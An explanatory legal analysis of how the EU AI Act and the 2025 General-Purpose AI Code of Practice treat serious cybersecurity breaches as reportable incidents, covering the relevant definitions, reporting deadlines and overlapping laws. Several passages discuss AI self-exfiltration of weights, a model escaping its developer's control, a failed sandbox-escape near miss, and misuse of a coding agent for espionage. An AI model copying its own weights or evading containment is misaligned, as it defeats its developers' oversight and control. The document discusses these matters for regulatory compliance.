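# Serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable incidents in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

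## What does EU law require when an AI model is involved in a serious incident?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a tool for sorting job applications. Chapter V concerns the models underneath them. It requires the companies behind the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code) sets out concrete steps for meeting that duty, which apply to the companies that sign it. Signatories must report a "serious cybersecurity breach" within five days. One example is the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model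 and allow anyone who copies them to run it. The Act itself sets no number of days for reporting incidents involving models, and its definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches.

### Which models, and whose

Under Article 3(63) of the Act, a general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many different products. Because that is hard to check, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a rough numerical test. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

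The duty to report incidents applies to a much smaller group, general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risks as those that are specific to the most advanced models and can have a significant impact on the EU market. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to belong to this group once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the Commission's figure for general-purpose models. The provider must then notify the Commission, but may argue that its model does not belong in the group. The Commission can also designate models using criteria in an annex to the Act.

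The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In their statement, which accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples from mid-2025. They also warned that hundreds of models might cross the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update it.

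Under Article 3(3), a provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, for money or for free. The company's location does not matter. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that the Act applies to anyone placing a general-purpose model on the EU market, including American developers. A bank that runs a customer-service bot on another company's model is not the model's provider, so Article 55 does not apply to it. A company that modifies a systemic-risk model heavily enough can become the provider of the modified version, which the Commission then also treats as a systemic-risk model, with the same duties. The Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover models with systemic risk, so these duties apply even if the provider releases the weights openly.

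### The four duties of Article 55

Article 55(1), whose text the compliance firm Prighter reproduces in *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, gives providers of these models four duties on top of those that apply to every general-purpose model:

- (a) to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model on purpose to find its weaknesses;
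- (b) to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from developing, marketing or using the model;
- (c) to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures;
- (d) to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Reports under (c) go to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The duty starts before there is anything to report. According to the recitals of the Code's chapter, the relevant information may be scattered, lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of a serious incident. Signatories therefore accept that they need tracking processes in place beforehand. They also recognise that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

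Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no other timing rule. This leaves open how long a provider may spend establishing the facts before it reports to the AI Office. The Code sets deadlines in days, which vary with the type of harm, but these are commitments made by the companies that signed it.

Point (d) requires ongoing protection but doesn't require reporting or set a timetable. The European Commission's *Recital 115* page, which contains a passage from the Act's preamble, gives some idea of what this protection involves. It lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks and model theft as things to guard against, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets through measures such as access controls.

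Points (c) and (d) impose separate duties, and a provider can breach either one alone, although a break-in at an AI company seems to involve both. Leaving a model's weights on a badly guarded server may violate (d) even if no one steals them. A provider with excellent security must still report under (c) if its model contributes to someone's death. If an intruder copies the weights, the provider has breached (d) only if its protection was inadequate. It must report the theft under (c) only if the theft counts as a serious incident, and nothing in (d) determines whether it does.

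Article 73 sets separate reporting rules for providers of high-risk AI systems. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, those providers report to national market surveillance authorities, which is a different route from the one for models. The deadlines and examples for Article 73 therefore do not automatically apply to Article 55.

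### What counts as a serious incident

Both regimes use the definition in Article 3(49). For an event to count as serious, an incident or malfunction "of an AI system" must have caused, directly or indirectly, at least one of four harms:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
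- (c) infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" widens the definition considerably. If a criminal uses a model to write malware that injures patients by shutting down a hospital, the incident at least arguably counts. But the harm has to happen, so a near miss falls outside the definition. Disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, so on the plain wording a power cut repaired the same afternoon might not qualify. The text sets no threshold of seriousness, however, for harm to fundamental rights.

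A more basic difficulty is that the definition refers to an AI system, while Article 55 concerns models. On a literal reading, an event involving a model that nobody has yet built into a product might never be a "serious incident", and Article 55(1)(c) would lose much of its point. Recital 115, however, says that if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident", the model's provider should track and report it. Recitals create no obligations, but courts use them to interpret the articles, and this one makes it fairly clear that the legislators meant the duty to cover models. The word "development" also suggests that an incident can count even if it happens before customers use the model. It is less clear how that fits with Article 3(63), which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

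The AI Office has adopted the broad reading. According to the European Commission's guidelines, it treats any incident or malfunctioning of a general-purpose model that leads to one of the four harms as a serious incident. It also considers that Article 55(1)(c) covers serious cybersecurity breaches, although Article 3(49) is not explicitly worded to include them. The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Christoph Winter, general editor of a new scholarly commentary on these provisions, said in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential ones "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". The definition of a serious incident, as applied to models, seems to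 be an example.

### What signing the Code does

The Commission appointed independent experts from industry, academia and policymaking to lead the drafting of the Code. There were 13 of them, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and they went through several rounds of comments from providers, civil society and other specialists over about nine months. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last deals with the Article 55 duties, which include incident reporting.

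Signing the Code is voluntary, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. The benefit of signing comes from Article 55(2), under which providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published (a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request). The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. The Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine.

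A provider that follows the Code has a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, but the Commission can still find that it broke the Act. The Code's statement of objectives includes the caveat that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Commentators sometimes call the Code's benefit a "presumption of conformity", which is wrong, or at least premature. Under such a presumption, the law treats the provider as compliant unless someone shows otherwise. Article 55(2) grants it for compliance with European harmonised standards, and only as far as those standards cover the duty in question. The Commission's guidelines draw the same contrast between standards and codes.

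A company that refuses to sign the Code has the same four duties. Article 55(2) requires it to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", and it has to report its measures to the AI Office. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing suggests a gap analysis that compares those measures with the Code's. It adds that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models, since the AI Office will understand less about how they work. A non-signatory has not promised to report a breach within five days, but it should expect to explain why its own timetable is good enough, so the Code probably has some influence even on companies that rejected it.

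The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must prove compliance on transparency and copyright in other ways. Fewer than 21 companies have taken on the reporting commitments in practice, because several signatories are small developers and the Safety and Security chapter is optional for companies that neither have nor plan a systemic-risk model.

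Meta is the most prominent developer that has not signed the Code. When it declined in July 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either.

### Dates, powers and fines

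The duties and the means of enforcing them arrived a year apart. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page gives the timetable:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin to apply, and models new to the market from then on must comply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

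Providers of new models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, though for the first year the AI Office could not fine anyone for failing to do so. The AI Omnibus, the EU's 2026 amendment of the Act, postponed rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not delay enforcement against model providers. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) listed this enforcement among the powers about to start.

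The Commission alone enforces these duties. Since August 2026 it can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to mitigate a risk and order a model's recall from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and put extra questions about Article 55 to providers of systemic-risk models. Outsiders may see little of the answers, because under Article 55(3) the Act's confidentiality rules cover any information the authorities obtain, including trade secrets. The same rules cover incident reports, so the absence of a public report is weak evidence that a provider never filed one.

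## What counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, and does the Code go further than the Act?

Measure 9.3 of the Code sets the deadlines for a signatory's first report to the AI Office. Points (1), (3) and (4) cover the harms listed in Article 3(49) of the Act. Point (2) adds an event not on that list, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues describe in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* as "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". A signatory has five days to report such a breach if the involvement of its model "(directly or indirectly) led to" it. The drafters defined some of these words in a glossary, but not "serious cybersecurity breach".

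### What the words cover

"Involvement" is loose enough to include cases where the model has not malfunctioned. A model that writes working attack code at a user's request, for example, is involved in whatever the user then does with the code. Under the glossary, "model" can mean any relevant version, including versions with different safeguards. Commitment 9, to which the measure belongs, applies "along the entire model lifecycle", so a breach can count even if the model has not yet reached the market.

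The Code does not explain how remote an "indirect" link may be. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets the same phrase, though only for high-risk AI systems. Under its test, an incident causes a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without the incident, and secondary effects count. Suppose a criminal who could have broken into a bank unaided in a month used a model to do it in a day. The break-in as it happened arguably depended on the model, so the link exists. The draft guidance leaves out harm that results from unexpected use. That would exclude little here, because the Code lists large-scale cyberattacks among the four risks that every signatory must assess, so a provider could hardly call hacking an unexpected use of its model.

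The deadline also applies if providers "establish or suspect with reasonable likelihood" that their model contributed to the breach, so they do not need to be certain of its role. However, this wording presupposes that a breach has occurred. A provider that sees strange traffic around its servers but cannot tell whether anyone got in does not clearly have to report yet.

In the Code, "including" introduces "a non-exhaustive set" that is also the minimum the term covers. Other events of the same kind can therefore count, such as an intruder tampering with a model's training data. But if cyberattacks are part of that minimum, a literal reader could conclude that every cyberattack carried out with a model's help is reportable, even a single phishing email that tricks one person into revealing a password. The word "serious" would then have no effect, so it makes more sense to apply it to the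 whole list. In its draft guidance, the Commission took a similar approach to infringements of fundamental rights, which Article 3(49) lists without the word "serious". It proposed counting only significant, large-scale interference, because authorities would otherwise receive reports that call for no action.

That still leaves the threshold open, because the Code gives no figure for a serious breach, whether in records stolen, systems affected or money lost. It is more precise about the non-state attackers that providers must guard against, describing them as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to EUR 1 million.

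The glossary does define "(self-)exfiltration of model weights". It occurs when an unauthorised actor, the model itself, or both together gain access to the model's weights or "associated assets" in secure storage, or transfer them out of it. An intruder who opens the files but fails to copy them has therefore still exfiltrated the weights in the Code's sense.

The final glossary does not define "associated assets". The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) used the phrase for any information critical to training a model, such as algorithmic insights, training data or training code. If the drafters kept that meaning, stealing only the training code also triggers the clause.

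The definition is also too broad in one respect, because "unauthorised" applies to the outside actor but not to the model. Read literally, the definition covers a model that works as a coding agent and copies its own weights to a new server because an engineer told it to. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this, and the requirement of a "breach" seems to rule it out.

### Four cases

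The clause fits best when someone uses a model to attack a third party. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a state-sponsored group linked to China that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. The clause requires an actual breach, not just an attempt, but it does not limit whose network is breached or where that network is. If such a group gets into one victim's systems and the breach is serious, the model's provider has to report it, even though the provider's own network is untouched.

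A model that copies its own weights out of secure storage is an even clearer case, since the drafters named self-exfiltration in the clause. They also treated it as a practical security problem elsewhere in the Code. They listed it alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies in the glossary's definition of "insider threats", and in an appendix they told signatories to run models in sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach.

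An outsider's theft of the weights does not fit the definition easily. If a thief copies the files with a stolen password, the model has done nothing, so it is odd to say that its involvement "led to" the theft. On a strict reading, the clause would apply only if the thief also used the model, for instance by tricking the provider's coding agent into opening the storage. But that reading would leave out the most obvious kind of theft, even though the definition expressly includes unauthorised actors. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets another part of the Code by looking at wording, context and purpose, and also considers *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should have practical effect. On that approach, stealing the weights involves the model closely enough for the definition to apply, because the weights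 are the model.

Not every theft of weights need be serious, though. Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect their models against theft, but exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, unofficial online edition). Commitment 9 has no such exemption, but a provider could reasonably argue that the theft of an outdated model's weights adds little risk and is therefore not a "serious" breach.

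The fourth case is an ordinary attack on the provider's own network, such as ransomware that locks its payroll system. Summaries often suggest that such attacks are reportable. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from the law firm network act legal, lists a "serious cybersecurity breach (including exfiltration of model weights, cyberattacks)" and leaves out the condition that the provider's model was involved. Under that condition, the clause does not plainly cover an attack that involved no model, however much it damages the company. The answer changes if the intruders reach the weights or, on the draft's meaning of "associated assets", the training code. It may also change if they wrote their ransomware with the provider's own model. In the first days after an attack, a provider may not know whether either has happened, so it probably has to investigate both before deciding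 that it has nothing to report.

### What changed from the third draft

The drafters reworded the clause between March and July 2025. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* already had a five-day deadline, but differed in several ways:

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A serious cybersecurity incident involving the model, or exfiltration of weights | A serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights and cyberattacks |
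| Link to the model | An incident or malfunction of the model led to the event | The model's involvement led to the event |
| Suspected link | No mention for this event | Enough to trigger the deadline |
| Deadline | Immediately, and within five days at most | Within five days |
| Start of the five days | When the provider learns of the incident | When it learns of its model's involvement |
| "Cyberattacks" | Defined in the glossary | Not defined |
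| Articles cited as the legal basis | 55(1)(c) and 56(2)(d) | 55(1) as a whole |

The final version defines the model's role more broadly, so a provider can no longer argue that there was no incident or malfunction because its model worked as intended. It is also more lenient about timing. If a provider discovers a break-in and learns only weeks later that its model was involved, it has five days from the later discovery to report, unless it had reason to suspect the link sooner.

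The missing definition matters less than it seems. The draft described a cyberattack as an unauthorised act against computer systems that exposes or corrupts their data, or makes it unavailable. This is close to how NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, defines an incident, and a court would probably arrive at something similar without a glossary definition. The draft's examples ranged from phishing to ransomware, so its definition would not have settled how serious an attack has to be.

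In a note to the third draft, the drafters said they had adapted the Article 73 rules for high-risk AI systems after commenters asked for clearer timelines and clearer evidence thresholds for reporting. Article 73 has deadlines of two, ten and fifteen days, and the Code uses the same deadlines for the same kinds of harm. Article 73 has no five-day deadline and does not mention breaches, so the drafters added the breach clause themselves.

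### A new duty or only a deadline?

On the broad reading, the Code makes serious breaches reportable whether or not they cause any of the harms in Article 3(49). On the narrow reading, point (2) only sets a reporting deadline for breaches that cause one of those harms.

The narrow reading has good support in the text. Commitment 9 covers "serious incidents", which Article 3(49) of the Act defines, and under the Code's glossary the Act's definitions "shall prevail" over any competing interpretation. A breach that causes none of the listed harms is not a serious incident, so nothing in Commitment 9 would apply to it. Measure 9.3 is titled "Reporting timelines", which suggests that it sets when to report, while the Act determines what to report. The information to be reported under Measure 9.2 includes the "resulting harm" and the victim, which also suggests that a reportable incident must involve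 harm. The opening statement to the third draft did allow context to override the Act's meaning of a term, but the glossary rule contains no such exception in either version.

Point (2) would still have a purpose under the narrow reading, because it would shorten the reporting deadline from fifteen days to five when a breach leads to serious property damage, and from ten days to five when it leads to a death. The shorter deadline makes sense because an intruder may still be inside the victim's network. But the drafters' leading example, the theft of a model's weights, would rarely count, since the thief may need months to do any harm with them and the provider may never learn of the harm.

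If the theft of model weights is itself one of the harms in Article 3(49), the most likely category is "serious harm to property". The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 would treat damage as serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. A company whose weights have been copied can still run the model as before, although its commercial loss may be enormous. Weights may also not be "property" in this sense, because most of the guidance's criteria, such as repair costs and cultural significance, suit physical objects better.

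The other harms also cover some cybersecurity breaches. Disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is irreversible, and the draft guidance gives as an example the loss of patient data or civil registries that nobody can reliably restore. A model-assisted attack that wipes a hospital's records could therefore qualify. An attack that only copies them would not, but it may infringe obligations that protect fundamental rights if it exposes personal data on a large scale. The two readings therefore agree on many of the worst attacks against third parties, and differ mainly on stolen weights and on espionage that takes secrets without damaging systems.

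The separate cybersecurity duty in Article 55(1)(d) can support either reading. The legislators attached no reporting duty to it, which favours the narrow reading. But Commitment 9 now cites the whole of Article 55(1) as its legal basis, whereas the draft cited only point (c) and the provision on codes of practice. A supporter of the broad reading could argue that reporting a breach also serves points (b) and (d), because the AI Office cannot judge whether risks are under control if it never learns of thefts. The broader citation is weak evidence, however, because the drafters also cited Article 55(1) as a whole for several other commitments.

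The broad reading fits the clause better. Under point (2), a breach triggers a report just as a death does under point (3), with no mention of further harm. The broad reading also fits the recitals, in which signatories agree to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. They also agree to read the chapter "in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act", and the Commission's 2025 guidelines record the AI Office's view that the duty in Article 55(1)(c) covers serious cybersecurity breaches. A signatory that did not report stolen weights would therefore be going against guidance it had agreed to follow, whatever the glossary implies.

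For signatories, the broad reading is safer and probably better. But the AI Office goes further and treats breaches as already covered by Article 55(1)(c) of the Act. If that is right, the Code adds only the five-day deadline, and companies that never signed it, such as Meta, must report breaches too. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives this position some support, reporting that the Commission based the form on Commitment 9 and offers it as a means of showing compliance with Article 55(1)(c). The position is still harder to defend than the broad reading of the Code, because the list of harms in Article 3(49) looks closed and a voluntary code cannot extend it for companies that did not sign. A non-signatory that declined to report a theft of model weights that caused none of those harms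 would have a serious argument before the Court of Justice.

### Stolen weights and near misses

The case for reporting such thefts before anyone comes to harm does not depend on how lawyers read the Code. Gomez and colleagues, most of them at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, tested when reporting rules catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They drew up eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs international attention. Assessors ask in turn:

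1. whether AI was a cause;
2. whether an exclusion applies, for example for military uses;
3. whether the incident is on a short list that calls for immediate escalation;
4. whether it shares a root cause with earlier incidents;
5. what kind of harm occurred and how severe it was;
6. whether the incident spreads across borders;
7. whether it does irreversible damage with effects in other countries;
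8. whether it was a near miss that exposed a wider weakness.

They then applied these steps to ten incidents and varied the facts to see when the outcome changed. Five, including the espionage with Claude Code, warranted escalation. Two warranted a lower-level alert, and three warranted no international response.

Gomez and colleagues find that rules which wait for confirmed harm miss incidents in which the developer sees the dangerous event but not its consequences. Theft of weights is an example, because the thief uses the model on other people's computers. They criticise Article 3(49) and a Californian law for this gap. Their own third criterion covers weight exfiltration, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and loss of the developer's control over a model, whether or not harm is confirmed. There is a precedent in public health, where World Health Organization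 rules require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues consider such early triggers justified where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage.

The argument is persuasive, but the test gives it only limited support. None of the ten incidents was a theft of weights, so the point about weights rests on reasoning about who can see what, and on the texts of the laws. The sample is small, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged the incidents differently. They also do not analyse Measure 9.3(2). On the broad reading, it is the kind of trigger they ask for, because a signatory would have to report stolen weights within five days without waiting to see what the thief does.

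Even then, the Code meets only part of their proposal. It has no comparable trigger for a model that gives real help with a biological weapon before anyone has been hurt, or for one that escapes its developer's control without breaching anything. It also has no rule for adding up small incidents. Signatories may put several similar serious incidents into one report, but a thousand minor break-ins with the same model would not clearly count as one serious breach. EU rules for the financial sector, by contrast, require firms to combine related computer incidents that share a root cause.

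The Code defines near misses as situations where a serious incident could have happened but did not, such as when a model tries to copy its weights but fails to get past the sandbox. Signatories do not have to file an incident report about a near miss, but they must take near misses into account when they identify risks. A near miss that casts doubt on whether a model's risks are acceptable can also require them to reassess their safety framework or update their report on the model. This also applies to near misses with similar models from other companies. The AI Office receives the updated documents within five business days of their approval, but signatories only have to finish an update to a model's report "within a reasonable amount of time".

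Near misses can also appear in the report on a later serious incident. The third draft called for any known near misses that preceded the incident. The final Code calls for patterns that the provider detected while monitoring the model on the market and can reasonably connect to the incident. It gives data on near misses as an example, so the report may now omit a single near miss that formed no pattern.

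Under the narrow reading of Measure 9.3(2), a theft of weights that has not yet caused harm would be a near miss. The AI Office might still learn of it from an updated report on the model, but perhaps months after the theft, when it may be too late to track down the copies or warn likely targets.

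## What must a provider report, and how quickly?

Once a signatory has an incident to report, Measure 9.3 of the Code gives it between two and fifteen days to send a first report. The period depends on what the involvement of its model led to:

| Result | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
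| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

One attack can fall into several rows. If criminals use a model to permanently wipe a hospital's records and a patient dies as a result, the provider has two days to report the disruption and ten to report the death. The Code has no rule on which deadline prevails, so the safe course is to meet the shortest one.

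The reporting deadlines are probably in calendar days. The Code uses "business days" elsewhere, for instance for sending the AI Office an updated safety framework, so a deadline that falls on a Sunday does not obviously move to Monday.

### When the deadline starts

Each period starts when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident. This could reward companies for not looking for incidents. Measure 9.1 reduces that risk by requiring signatories to review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases for information about serious incidents. Signatories must also tell users, companies that build on their models and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting incidents to the signatory or to the authorities. A provider that ignored a detailed customer complaint would struggle to argue that it was unaware of the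 incident.

The Code does not define awareness, so it is less clear whose knowledge counts. A provider might date awareness from an engineer's first look at the logs or from the security team's conclusion a week later. The earlier date fits the Code better, at least if the engineer had good reason to suspect the model. If the later date counted, the Code's rule that a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report would have little effect.

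Measure 9.3 allows a later first report in "exceptional circumstances" but gives no examples and sets no maximum delay. An attack that locks the provider out of its own records might qualify. Incomplete information probably would not, because signatories must already record any missing information in the report under Measure 9.2. The exception covers only the first report, and the Act's requirement to report without undue delay still applies.

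The European Commission also expects "proactive reporting" from providers of models with systemic risk who have not signed the Code, according to its published answers to common questions.

### What the reports contain

Measure 9.2 lists nine items of information. The first seven belong in the initial report:

1. the start and end dates of the incident, or the best estimates;
2. the resulting harm and who suffered it;
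3. the chain of events that led to the incident;
4. the model involved;
5. a description of the available material on the model's involvement;
6. what the provider has done or intends to do in response;
7. what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do.

The provider can report the remaining two items later, since they usually take longer to work out. Item 8 is a root cause analysis, which describes the model outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. Item 9 covers related patterns that the provider detected while monitoring the model on the market.

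When weights are stolen, items 6 and 7 are probably the most useful in the first days. The provider could report that it has cancelled the passwords the thief used, and recommend that the AI Office warn likely targets. Item 2 is harder to complete, because the thief may not have harmed anyone yet. Item 8 fits poorly if an outsider copied the files without using the model, because there are no outputs to analyse. The drafters seem to have written the list more for misuse and malfunction than for theft.

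Signatories report "to the best of their knowledge", in detail that matches the severity of the incident. They may redact information only as far as other EU law requires.

### Follow-up reports and records

While an incident is unresolved, the provider must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks, updating the first report and adding whatever it has learned about the other items. The provider must send a final report covering all nine items within 60 days of resolving the incident.

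Under the Code's glossary, an incident is resolved once the provider has adopted corrective measures to rectify the harm, "if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. A theft of weights can therefore count as resolved even if the thief still has them. The definition does not require the AI Office to agree, so a provider that wants to stop filing monthly reports has some reason to declare an incident resolved early. But doing so starts the 60-day deadline for the final report, including its root cause analysis.

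Suppose a provider learns on 1 March that its model helped someone copy its weights:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The provider becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| 6 March | Last day for the initial report |
| 3 April | Last day for the first intermediate report |
| 20 April | The provider has taken corrective measures and resolves the incident |
| 19 June | Last day for the final report |

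These dates apply if the provider sends each report on the last permitted day. If it sent the initial report on 3 March, the first intermediate report would be due by 31 March. If the incident were still unresolved after 20 April, a second intermediate report would be due by 1 May. The AI Office might wait 110 days after the provider learned of the theft for a complete root cause analysis, although the intermediate report should contain whatever the provider has found when it sends that report.

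A provider can cover similar incidents in one report if they occur "within the reporting timelines" and it meets the deadlines for the first one. In the example, it could include a second theft on 5 March in the report due the next day. The rule is unclear for a theft that happens and is discovered on 10 March. The phrase "the report(s) of the first serious incident" might allow the provider to wait for the intermediate report of 3 April. That would give it 24 days instead of five, which is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the deadline, so a cautious provider would report by 15 March.

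Measure 9.4 requires signatories to keep the documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. If the example took place in 2027, the provider would have to keep a final report dated 19 June until at least 19 June 2032.

### The Commission's template

The Commission published its form for these reports in PDF and Word on 4 November 2025. According to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025), the Commission wanted the form to promote consistent and transparent reporting.

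Like the Code, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm act legal compares this to data protection law, where reporting a breach does not automatically lead to sanctions, but adds that it "remains to be seen" whether the principle will hold in practice. That caution is reasonable because the Commission's statement does not promise immunity. A root cause analysis that describes failed safeguards could be very useful to the Commission if it later investigated the provider's security under Article 55(1)(d).

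Providers must report in stages, but act legal found no clear field on the form for models to mark a report as initial, intermediate or final. The Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, the *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has boxes for the type of report. Until the Commission adds similar boxes to the form for models, providers would do well to write in the stage themselves.

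### Other laws that the same breach may trigger

A provider that loses its weights may have to report under several laws with different deadlines and triggers. Besides the Act, these include NIS2, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, the EU's main law on personal data), and the advanced AI laws of California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act).

| Law | What triggers a report | First report due |
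|---|---|---|
| The Code, Measure 9.3(2) | A serious cybersecurity breach that the model's involvement led to | 5 days |
| Article 73 of the Act | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| NIS2 | A significant incident, including one that could cause severe disruption or considerable damage | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notification in 72 |
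| GDPR | A breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours |
| SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours |

Article 73 of the AI Act (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*) is stricter than the Code in some respects. The provider must report immediately once it establishes a link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident, and the fifteen days are only an outer limit. Before informing the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. National authorities must then take appropriate measures within seven days, whereas Commitment 9 sets no deadline for the AI Office to respond.

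Article 73 would rarely apply to stolen weights, because it requires both a high-risk system and one of the harms in Article 3(49). It will probably have little practical effect before December 2027, because the AI Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk systems. Latham & Watkins advise companies that fall under both Article 73 and Article 55 to align their reporting processes where possible.

Article 73 also limits double reporting. Financial firms, for example, already report major computer incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that an incident involving an AI system in financial services requires an additional report under the AI Act only if it involves fundamental rights. Article 55 has no such exception, so a provider of a model with systemic risk may have to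 report the same breach to several authorities.

NIS2 covers mostly medium-sized and large organisations in particular sectors, such as cloud computing and data centres. AI model development is not one of these sectors, but a provider that also sells cloud services may be covered. The GDPR applies if the breach affects personal data. Lawyers disagree about when a model's weights contain such data, but an intruder who gains access to the weights may also gain access to customers' conversations with the model.

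The NIS2 and GDPR deadlines start running when the provider becomes aware of the incident, whatever the model's role. If the provider in the example had discovered a reportable intrusion on 20 February but learned of its model's part in it only on 1 March, the 72 hours under both laws would have ended on 23 February, eleven days before the Code's deadline.

The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a proposal separate from the AI Omnibus, would change some of these rules. According to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*, it would extend the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and require companies to notify the authorities only of breaches that pose a high risk. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* notes that the NIS2 deadlines and thresholds would stay the same. Companies would file reports under NIS2, the GDPR, DORA and other laws through a single entry point, on a principle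 that the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* calls "report once, share many".

The proposed entry point does not cover AI incidents, as the telecoms company Telefónica points out in *Regulatory Simplification*. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE asked lawmakers to add the AI Act to it in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026). The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing deadlines remained in force.

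### Harm as a condition in American state laws

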